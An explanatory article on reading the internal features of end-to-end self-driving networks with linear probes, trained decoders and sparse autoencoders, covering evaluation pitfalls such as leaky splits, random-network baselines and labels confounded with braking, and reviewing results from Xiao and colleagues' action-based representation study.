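# Linear probes and trained decoders for reading the features of end-to-end driving networks

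## What is inside an end-to-end driving network, and what does it mean to read it?

An end-to-end driving network is a machine-learning model that takes in raw sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs either a planned trajectory for the next few seconds or a direct command for steering and speed. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such a system as a fully differentiable program. This means that engineers can calculate how a small change in any internal weight would change the error at the output, and can use this to adjust all the weights together to improve the driving.

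The idea goes back to 1988, when a small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. The chipmaker NVIDIA revived it in 2016. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are now developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

An end-to-end driving network computes many numbers between the sensor data and the driving decision. These numbers are called features, or activations, and none of them is labeled "pedestrian" or "red light". To find out whether the network has registered a red light, a researcher has to build a tool that turns features into a statement about the road. This is called reading the network. The usual tools are small classifiers called probes and larger networks called decoders.

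### One camera frame, from pixels to trajectory

NVIDIA's network, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), is one of the simplest end-to-end driving networks. It has nine layers and about 250,000 weights. It takes an image from one front camera and outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car drives straight. Human steering was the only training signal. The designers intended the five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, to extract features and the three layers after them to act as a controller, but they acknowledged that end-to-end training does not cleanly separate the two functions.

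They also read the activations by eye. When they plotted the first two layers' activations for an image of an unpaved road, the outline of the road appeared, although nobody had trained the network to find roads. For an image of a forest, the same layers gave mostly noise. Reading by eye works for early layers because they keep the layout of the image, which usually disappears deeper in a network.

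In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, for example, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses one front camera. Each frame of 512 by 512 pixels first enters an image encoder, a vision transformer that cuts the frame into patches and relates them to one another. The encoder returns a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each a list of 384 numbers. A small adapter then adjusts these tokens for driving.

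Alongside the image tokens, the planner keeps one more vector of 384 numbers, called the query. At first the query contains only the car's last four seconds of motion and the route instruction (straight, left or right). Four transformer blocks then update it by attention, which mixes in information from the image tokens and weights some tokens more than others. After the fourth block, the image can affect the plan only through the query, which makes the query convenient to read.

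The policy head, a small network, turns the query into 50 candidate manoeuvres. Each consists of 20 pairs of acceleration and turning rate, a quarter of a second apart. Simple equations of motion convert these pairs into positions over five seconds. A scoring network estimates each candidate's average distance from the path the human driver took, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest estimate.

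The policy is the part of a model that chooses the driving action. In this planner, it consists of the query, the head and the scorer. In NVIDIA's network, it is the whole model, because no separate part chooses the action.

### The missing object list

In the older design, the modular stack, one component detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. Each passes its output to the next in a form that people can inspect. Chen and colleagues credit this design with easier interpretation and debugging. However, errors compound from one component to the next, and engineers tune each component for its own goal instead of for good driving.

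An object list helps investigators trace what driving software got wrong before a crash. In March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her. The software first detected her by radar, 5.6 seconds before impact, and classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it then labelled her "other" and "vehicle", alternated between those two several times, and changed to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. It never labelled her "pedestrian". At each change the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her predicted path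 fully in the car's own lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Those records identify two specific faults in the software. Its labels were unstable, and one of its rules discarded history. Uber later changed that rule. The records do not explain the whole crash, however. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

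If Gagvani and colleagues' planner had been driving, its records would contain the image, the tokens, the query and 50 candidate paths. An investigator could see from these that the chosen path did not brake, but could not tell whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian, mispredicted her direction, or got both right and still planned badly. Each failure calls for a different repair.

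Companies that develop self-driving systems acknowledge that end-to-end networks are hard to inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, recalling that the modular approach "was so much easier to debug". Tesla dropped it because writing down human values as code proved too hard. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), though it has a commercial interest in that argument because its rivals are building such systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle course, in which error signals flow through the entire model in training, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road map so that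 other software can check them. "End-to-end" therefore describes how a network is trained, and such a network can still produce readable outputs along the way.

### Training and testing

Most networks in this literature learn by behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce an expert driver's recorded actions. For each recorded situation *s* with expert action *a*, training reduces a loss ℓ(π(*s*), *a*), the distance between the action of the policy π and the expert's. The method is simple and needs no simulator, but the recordings contain few examples of recovery from mistakes, so a policy that drifts off the expert's path soon reaches situations absent from its training data.

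In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, from rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. It must be able to crash safely while it learns, so nearly all of this training happens in simulation. Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end system trained this way that could compete with imitation. That assessment is now dated, since Waymo lists reinforcement learning in simulation among the methods that train its driver.

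A world model is a network that predicts how the scene will evolve, given the car's actions. It summarises the scene and its history in a compact vector, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one. MILE, a driving agent that combines a world model with imitation, is the main example in research on reading driving networks. MILE also produces a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the surroundings in which each cell has a label such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. BEV maps are popular because they put the output of several sensors into one coordinate frame and people can read them quickly.

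Researchers score the finished policy in one of two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they compare its planned trajectory with what the human driver did in a recording. This takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but it doesn't test whether the policy can recover from its own errors, and it penalises sensible plans that differ from the recorded one, such as merging a little later. Waymo likens it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what it encounters next.

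CARLA, an open-source simulator, is the standard closed-loop test bed. It records the true state of every vehicle and traffic light, so labels for training probes can be taken directly from the simulator. Real-world work often uses Waymo's public datasets. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 400,000 nine-second scenes of movement, sampled ten times a second. Waymo's end-to-end dataset contains camera images and focuses on rare situations such as construction zones. Gagvani and colleagues used this end-to-end dataset and evaluated only in open loop.

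The choice of dataset affects what a readout can show. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on the motion dataset. These policies receive the state of surrounding vehicles as input instead of pixels, so they do no perception. A probe on their features can test whether a policy predicts where a car will go, but not whether a camera network would have detected the car.

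### Four ways to read the features

The main readouts differ in what researchers train and in whether that training touches the driving network.

| Readout | What training adjusts | What stays fixed | Effect on the driving network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One layer of weights | The whole driving network | None |
| Trained decoder on frozen features | A decoder with many layers | The whole driving network | None |
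| Auxiliary head | The head and the driving network, together | Only layers that researchers froze beforehand | Its labels shape the features |
| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder and a decoder that rebuild the features | The whole driving network | None, unless researchers feed the rebuilt features back in |

The linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Take the feature vector *h* that a layer computes for a frame, and predict the answer as

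softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

Here *W* holds one row of weights for each possible answer, *b* holds one offset for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A probe that reads which of three colours a traffic light is showing from a query of 384 numbers has 3 × 384 + 3 = 1,155 parameters. Researchers fit these on frames where they know the colour. For a quantity such as distance, they drop the softmax and fit a linear regression. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, and they block the probe's error signal from reaching the model.

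A probe this weak is useful because it can recover a fact only from a form that requires no more than weighing and adding. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. Both contain the lion, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the danger in time to run. Likewise, the camera pixels already contain everything the network can extract from them about the traffic light, and a linear probe tests whether the network has made that information easy to recover. To measure how much the network contributed, researchers can train the same probe on the network's input, a comparison known as the raw-input baseline.

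A trained decoder can recover facts that are encoded in complex ways across many features, and its output can be a whole BEV map, an image or a set of boxes around objects. However, the decoder may compute the answer from pieces of information that the policy never combines. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language models, Belinkov (2021) describes a disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Some researchers recommend linear probes, while others hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. A strong decoder comes closer to measuring the total information in the features, while a linear probe comes closer to measuring the part that is easy to extract.

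With an auxiliary head, researchers train the decoder and the policy at the same time. Gagvani and colleagues attached a head that draws a depth map, an estimate of the distance to each part of the image, and trained the whole planner on a weighted sum:

total loss = trajectory loss + scoring loss + 0.1 × adversarial loss + 0.1 × depth loss.

(The adversarial term trains the scorer on slightly distorted trajectories.) Backpropagating the depth error trains the adapter behind the image encoder to preserve geometry. The designers added the depth head for this purpose, because a recorded trajectory alone gives the encoder very little to learn from. A good depth map therefore partly reflects what the designers trained the network to do. Deleting the depth head after training would not change how the car drives, but a planner trained without it would have learned different features.

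A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites a feature vector as a small number of active units, drawn from a dictionary that is usually larger than the vector, and is trained to rebuild the vector from those units. In Gagvani and colleagues' version, the dictionary has 384 units, as many as the query has dimensions, and at most 24 may be active for any frame. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable thing. To find out, they collect the scenes in which a unit is most active and look for what those scenes share. They therefore use their judgement to name the units after training, whereas with a probe they use it to choose the labels beforehand.

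### Present or used?

Suppose a linear probe reads the colour of the traffic light from the query almost perfectly. Its high score shows that the features correlate with the colour, but not whether the network uses the colour to decide when to stop. Belinkov points out that this limit applies to probes in general, because researchers train them after the model and separately from it.

A probe can read a feature that the policy doesn't use. Suppose a network has two features, *h*₁ for whether the light is red and *h*₂ for the car's speed, and its policy brakes whenever *h*₂ is close to zero. A probe on *h*₁ will read the light without error, but changing *h*₁ will never change the driving. Chen and colleagues describe a realistic version. A car waiting at a red light has zero speed and a pressed brake for many frames in a row, so a policy trained by copying can learn to brake because the car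 is slow. This policy matches one that brakes because of the light on the recorded red-light frames, but it stays stopped when the light turns green.

Researchers therefore have two questions to answer, with separate evidence for each.

- **Is the fact present in the features?** A readout answers this if it predicts the fact on frames outside its training data, and does so better than a suitable baseline.
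- **Does the policy use it?** Answering this takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the features of the running network, followed by a look at what happens to the trajectory.

If a linear probe fails to find a fact in the features, the policy may still use that fact, because its later layers can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Two interventions recur in this research, steering and erasure. Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the features, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If *v* represents "red light" and the policy uses it, the planned path should shorten as α grows. Erasure removes from the features whatever a probe could use to predict a fact, such as whether the light is red. If the car still stops at red lights after a successful erasure, the policy was relying on something else.

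## How is a linear probe trained, and what can its score prove?

A linear probe is quick to train, but its score is easy to misread because the probe can do well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Language-model researchers developed most of the checks for this problem, which also apply to driving networks with some changes.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the planner built by Gagvani and colleagues registers red lights. They first freeze the network, then choose a layer to read. The query is a more convenient choice than the grid of image tokens, which holds about 393,000 numbers per frame. A probe with that many weights could fit almost any set of labels.

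For large layers, Alain and Bengio suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the features or averaging each channel over the image. This choice can change the result. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes to locate figures in drawn scenes from the features of DINOv3, a pretrained image network. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the probe predicts. When they switched from the network's summary token to an average over image patches, R² rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for small animals and fell from 0.89 to 0.77 for larger figures.

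Next, the researcher runs recorded frames through the network and stores the features *h*ᵢ and the label *y*ᵢ for each frame *i*. For real recordings, the labels usually have to come from human annotators. Training then looks for the weights *W* and offsets *b* that minimise the cross-entropy

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ), where *p*(· | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

This sum is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct colour in every frame. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and researchers cannot blame a low score on an unlucky run.

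For quantities, the usual form of linear regression is ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖².

The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose λ using a separate validation set. Jeon and colleagues avoided regression by dividing the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid and training the probe to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy.

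Researchers often train and score a probe at each of several layers. No layer can contain more information about the scene than the layer before it, yet probe scores often rise with depth, because later layers make the information easier to extract. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object categories, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% on the pixels to 31% after the last block.

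### Testing on whole drives

The test frames have to come from drives that are not in the probe's training set. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the probe can get the colour of the traffic light right by memorising which colour went with that street. For the same reason, 1,000 frames from 20 drives are much weaker evidence than 1,000 frames from 1,000 drives, and error bars should come from resampling whole drives.

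Chemists face the same problem with molecules that share a skeleton. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, trained probes on the features of a network that designs molecules and on standard chemical descriptors, which involve no network. Under a random split, the descriptors predicted drug-likeness slightly better than the network's features. When the researchers put all molecules with the same skeleton on the same side of the split, the network's score hardly changed, but R² for the descriptors fell from 0.612 to 0.568, which put the network's features ahead. A leaky split can therefore distort a comparison even when it barely changes the main score.

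### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of frames that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 frames contain a pedestrian on a crossing. A probe that labels every frame "no pedestrian" scores 98% without detecting any pedestrians. A probe that detects the pedestrian in 15 of those 20 frames and raises 15 false alarms also scores 98%.

The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision, the share of the probe's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

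F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct alarms, FP false alarms and FN missed cases. The probe that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0, and the other has an F1 of 0.6. Jeon and colleagues used the macro version, which averages F1 over all the classes with equal weight, so a grid cell that vehicles rarely enter counts as much as a busy one.

Accuracy and F1 both need to be compared with the score of a trivial guess. For accuracy, this is the score from always guessing the most common class. For F1, if 30% of frames show a red light, always answering "red" scores 0.46.

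### What a nonlinear probe gains and loses

A probe with a hidden layer, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has the same strengths and risks as a larger decoder, including the risk that it memorises the labels.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how easily a probe memorises. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vector that the language model ELMo produces for that word in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

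A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was far better than the linear probe at memorising, but only 0.1 points better on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

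The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for the plural ending and the proper name, which the linear probe was less able to do. A driving probe could similarly combine "junction ahead" with "car slowing" to produce "red light".

Still, linear probes can't recover some kinds of structure. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, their simplest probe reached 89.0% and an MLP 92.3%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Most researchers on driving networks start with a linear probe because its success is easier to interpret. If it fails, a small MLP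 with a control is a sensible next step.

Control tasks are hard to transfer to driving. A probe can memorise a tag for each word because words recur, but frames do not recur in the same way, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond properties of single words. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels. For quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports the reduction in error, 1 − (error on real labels / error on shuffled labels), with the shuffled-label error averaged over ten shuffles. A test closer to the original control task would give each drive one random label and put frames from that drive in both the training and test sets, so that a high score would show that the probe was recognising drives.

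*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score, which measures success on random tags, depends on the probe alone. The objection has some force, since the features can make memorising easier or harder, and selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the features. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, probably because the first layer makes each word's identity easier to recover.

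### Description length

Another approach measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat probing as compression. A sender has the features and labels for every frame, while a receiver has only the features. They ask how many bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover all the labels.

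In their "online" version, the sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels with no help from the features, at a cost of log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those examples and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ(labels in block *j* + 1 | features in block *j* + 1),

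where *p*ⱼ is the probe trained on the first *j* blocks. If the features encode the fact plainly, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the later blocks cost little. If the probe has to memorise, every new block is expensive.

On ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so by accuracy alone the layer would appear to encode random tags better than real ones. Description length, where lower is better, gives the opposite ranking, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. It was also more stable, since changing the random seed reversed the ranking of two layers by accuracy but not by description length.

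The online version requires only an ordinary probe, retrained on growing portions of the data. For driving, each portion should consist of whole drives. Otherwise the next portion will contain near-duplicates of training frames, which take few bits to transmit, and the features will look better organised than they are.

### What the network contributed

None of the checks so far shows that the driving network learned anything, because a fact might already be easy to read from the input. The raw-input baseline tests for this, and Jeon and colleagues report the probe's score on the features minus its score on the input. They needed to subtract because one of their policies receives five time steps and another only one, so the unadjusted scores are hard to compare.

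For a network that takes in camera images, this baseline is too easy to beat, because a weighted sum of pixels can recognise very little and almost any nonlinear processing will improve on it. In Alain and Bengio's small network for reading handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. A second baseline is therefore the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

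A linear probe can succeed on a random network because a wide random layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. Kutluozen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. How much a probe can recover from random features in practice depends on the task.

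Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that probes scored nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. In the molecule study, A S and colleagues found that the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property they probed. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.581 for the untrained network and 0.586 for the trained one. Their shuffled-label control scored at chance, as it should, so it could not have revealed the problem. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand industrial machines, includes a probe for whether a machine has a fault. Simple statistics of the sensor signal gave an accuracy of 0.83 and an untrained network gave 0.84, as good as the trained model. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for certain properties of numbers, and concludes that probe results need both an input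 baseline and a random-network baseline before they count as evidence of learning.

In vision, training made a larger difference. With DINOv3, Kutluozen and colleagues obtained an average R² of 0.88 from the trained network and 0.33 from the random one. Part of that gap arose because their choice of λ penalised the random features more heavily. When they tuned λ for the random network, its R² doubled to 0.66. The trained network's remaining advantage was mostly in locating the small animals. For driving, this suggests that a probe may be able to read the position of a large, nearby lorry even from a random network, so locating a distant pedestrian is a better test of what training added.

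*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing every interpretability finding this way. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper also recommends milder randomisation, such as resetting only one block of layers. This would suit a planner built on a pretrained image encoder, where resetting everything after the encoder would show what training on driving data added to the information already in the encoder.

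### When the label goes along with the driver's action

In driving data, the facts researchers most want to find tend to coincide with the car's actions. For example, cars brake at red lights. Any driving network must represent its next action somewhere, so a probe trained to detect red lights may detect upcoming braking instead.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 test frames show a red light. The car is about to brake in 270 of these and in 90 frames without a red light, for example when the car ahead is slowing.

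| | Red light | No red light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to brake | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Not about to brake | 30 | 610 | 640 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A probe that reads only "about to brake" and answers "red" whenever that is true would be right in 270 + 610 = 880 frames, an accuracy of 88%, against 70% for always guessing the majority class. Its precision is 270/360 = 0.75 and its recall is 270/300 = 0.9, which gives an F1 of about 0.82. A probe on an untrained network would probably do worse, since that network has not learned when to brake. The probe seems to have found the traffic light by all of these measures, even though its only information about the light comes from the braking.

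Testing the probe on only the 360 braking frames exposes the problem. It predicts "red" for every one, so its 75% accuracy is the share of those frames with a red light. A probe that detected the light's color could score well above this, because it could tell the 270 red-light frames from the other 90.

In another version of this test, the researcher shuffles the labels "red" and "not red" among the braking frames, separately shuffles them among the other frames, and trains a second probe on the shuffled labels. This preserves the link between the labels and braking but removes any other link between the labels and the frames. A probe that reads only braking would score 88% on the shuffled labels too, so the difference between the two scores would be zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on language models, where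 a probe could predict the label from a state's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes scored higher than their shuffled-label counterparts. In driving, the groups may need to be finer than "braking" and "not braking", because cars may brake harder for a red light than for slow traffic.

A probe trained to detect the state of the light may also use braking, even if the network encodes the light clearly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe will use a correlated feature, even when the correct feature alone gives perfect accuracy, if the correlated feature agrees with the label on the hardest examples. Their proof applies to probes whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression also approaches this boundary if it is trained long enough and a straight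 boundary can separate the classes.

An invented example shows why. Let *h*₁ be +2 for a nearby red light and +0.5 for a distant one, and −2 and −0.5 for nearby and distant lights that are not red. Let *h*₂ be +1 when the car is about to brake and −1 when it is not. Braking always matches the light when the light is distant, but not always when it is nearby. A probe that uses only *h*₁ makes no errors, and its nearest example lies 0.5 from the boundary. A probe with weights of 0.8 on *h*₁ and 0.6 on *h*₂ also makes no errors, but its nearest example lies 1.0 away. Training therefore favors the second probe, which mixes the light with the braking. The same flaw affects many erasure methods, because they use a probe to identify what to remove.

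A more direct remedy is to use images that differ only in the fact being probed, so the probe cannot infer the label from anything else in the picture. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to produce sets of such images, such as ones that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present.

The same idea can test an existing probe. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) call a fact weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on ordinary data, and strongly decodable if the same probe also responds correctly when they change the inputs the fact depends on. They trained a probe on a robot-arm policy to predict how much of the task remained, and it reached an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a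 pear to an apple, but kept the camera image the same. The probe's output barely changed, so it had probably been relying on the image and ignoring the instruction. Adding swapped instructions to the training data corrected this, but R² fell to 0.33, partly because the labels for the swapped cases were rough guesses.

Even if two matched images differ only in whether a traffic light is green or red, the network may plan to brake only for the red one. A probe could then tell the images apart by detecting either the light or the plan. The best frames for avoiding this problem are those in which the plan should be the same for both colours, such as when the car is standing behind a stopped lorry.

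### What a high score and a low score license

A high score on unseen drives supports only the claim that a weighted sum of this layer's features predicts this label on this kind of data. If the score also beats that of a probe on the same architecture with random weights, training the network made the label easier to read from its features. If the score stays high among frames with the same action, the probe has found more than the driver's behaviour.

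However, a high score does not prove that the network uses the fact. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where every example had the same value of some property, so learning the property could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it. A high score also does not mean that the fact is prominent in the features. In DINOv3, the positions that the probe read well accounted for only 18% of the variation in the features. Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering along such a direction to work on familiar scenes and degrade on unfamiliar ones, though they have not tested this.

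A low score supports even less, because it can have many causes. Theodoridis and colleagues state that by "not encoded" they mean only "not linearly encoded". The fact may be present in a nonlinear form or in another layer, or averaging over the image may have removed it. The labels may also be poor, or the examples too few. To check the data, a researcher can train a separate network to predict the label straight from the images. Belinkov calls its score a skyline, an estimate of the best achievable score. If that network also fails, the low probe score is not evidence about the driving network. If it succeeds, and a linear probe on an earlier layer of the driving network does too, the driving network has discarded the fact between the two layers or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

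## Does learning to copy a driver teach a network to recognise hazards and red lights?

Behaviour cloning shows a network when the expert braked but not why, so its features may or may not represent red lights. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in CARLA in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained camera encoders only on driving actions, froze them, and fitted linear probes for hazards, red lights and the car's heading.

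The practical aim was to reduce hand labelling. Recorded actions cost almost nothing to collect, and if training on them already makes information about hazards and red lights easy to read from the network's features, a small labelled set should be enough to extract it.

### Three ways to train on actions

Each action-trained encoder takes a small camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command (keep to the lane, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction). ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, processes the image, and a final layer combines its output with the speed and command into 512 features. Let *z*ₜ be the features at time *t* and *a*ₜ the expert's action (steering, acceleration and braking). The three training schemes differ in what the network has to predict.

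- **Behaviour cloning** predicts *a*ₜ from *z*ₜ.
- **The inverse model** predicts *a*ₜ from *z*ₜ and *z*ₜ₊₁. It receives two successive observations and works out which action led from the first to the second.
- **The forward model** predicts *z*ₜ₊₁ from *z*ₜ and *a*ₜ. On its own, this task has a useless solution, in which the encoder outputs zeros for every image and the prediction is always right. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it on the inverse model's task as well.

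The expert was CARLA's autopilot program, which drove for about 50 hours in one simulated town. Three cameras recording 20 frames a second would produce 10.8 million images in that time, though the paper prints 108 million. Xiao and colleagues trained the probes on only about 36,000 labelled images, or half an hour of driving, and tested them on about an hour of driving in a second town that no encoder had seen in training.

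Three of the four facts are yes-or-no: whether a pedestrian is in the car's lane less than 10 metres away, whether a vehicle is, and whether a red light less than 10 metres away applies to the lane. The fourth is the angle between the car and its lane.

### What the probes could read

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues probed an encoder with random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also probed one trained with ST-DIM, a contrastive method that teaches the encoder to judge whether two frames are consecutive, without using actions. The table gives F1 for the three hazards and the average heading error in degrees, all measured in the unseen town.

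| Encoder training | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Heading, left | Heading, straight | Heading, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 11.38° | 1.85° | 24.68° |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 11.69° | 2.83° | 25.55° |
| Contrastive | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 10.43° | 2.62° | 18.75° |
| Forward model | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 5.35° | 0.52° | 6.61° |
| Inverse model | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 3.57° | 0.46° | 3.78° |
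| Behaviour cloning | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 4.89° | 1.24° | 6.25° |

Behaviour cloning beat the random network on every fact, so training on actions made all four easier to read. Its advantage over encoders trained without actions varied. For red lights, cloning scored 0.75 and the best encoder trained without actions scored 0.53. For vehicles, ImageNet pretraining alone reached 0.75, not far below cloning's 0.81. For pedestrians, cloning did no better than the contrastive method. The pedestrian score of 0.47 is also poor. If precision and recall were equal, the probe would miss more than half the pedestrians, and more than half its detections would be false.

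The cloned encoder's advantage on red lights was larger in the new town than in the training town. On test drives in the training town, the cloned encoder scored 0.86 and the contrastive encoder 0.76. In the new town, the cloned encoder's score fell by 0.11 and the contrastive encoder's by 0.23.

The heading results are the least surprising, though they look the most impressive. A car that is not pointing along its lane needs to steer back, so the heading angle carries nearly the same information as the steering the network learned to predict. The controller that Xiao and colleagues later built steers using only this angle.

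The ranking of cloning against the inverse model deserves little weight. The published error bars are at most two points of F1, but they come from retraining the probe on one encoder, so they leave out variation between training seeds. Xiao and colleagues trained each encoder from three random seeds, noted that the seeds differed meaningfully, and kept the one that drove best in the training town.

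### Does the driving have to be good?

Earlier robotics research had trained inverse models on random actions. To test whether expert driving was better training data, Xiao and colleagues recorded about 20 hours of the car moving at random, hitting things and driving over pavements. They compared encoders trained on this data with encoders trained on 20 hours of expert driving.

| Encoder and data | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Heading, left | Heading, straight | Heading, right |
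|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, expert | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 9.01° | 2.77° | 18.37° |
| Contrastive, random | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 9.70° | 2.98° | 15.89° |
| Forward, expert | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 4.87° | 0.52° | 6.07° |
| Forward, random | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 11.54° | 1.20° | 19.14° |
| Inverse, expert | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 3.02° | 0.42° | 5.06° |
| Inverse, random | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 8.50° | 1.45° | 13.14° |

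Both action-based methods did better on every fact when trained on expert data rather than random driving. The forward model trained on random driving scored below an untrained network on all three hazards.

Random driving changes the images as well as the actions. A car on the pavement rarely has a normal view of a traffic light. The contrastive method helps to separate the two effects because it does not use actions. With random data, its red-light score fell by 16 points and the inverse model's fell by 14, so the change in images could account for the inverse model's entire drop. For pedestrians, the contrastive score fell by only 2 points and the inverse model's by 19, which is much better evidence that the expert's actions mattered.

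### Driving on the decoded facts

Xiao and colleagues then used the decoded facts to drive, replacing the layers that predicted actions with a simple hand-written controller. The controller steers to reduce the heading angle, brakes if any of the three hazard outputs is on, and otherwise aims for 20 km/h. They tuned it on the true facts from the simulator until it completed every episode in the training town, so that later failures there would come from the decoded facts and not from the controller.

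In the driving tests, a three-layer network replaced the linear probe and was fine-tuned together with the encoder, so the features were no longer frozen. Most runs used five hours of labelled driving. In the new town with regular traffic, the car whose encoder was pretrained by cloning a driver completed 61% of episodes and crossed 8% of traffic lights on red. A car whose encoder started from random weights completed 37% and crossed 18% on red. Pretraining made more difference when labels were scarce. With half an hour of labels, 20 hours of cloning raised success on the training town's empty roads from 25% to 98%, although success in the new town reached only 17%.

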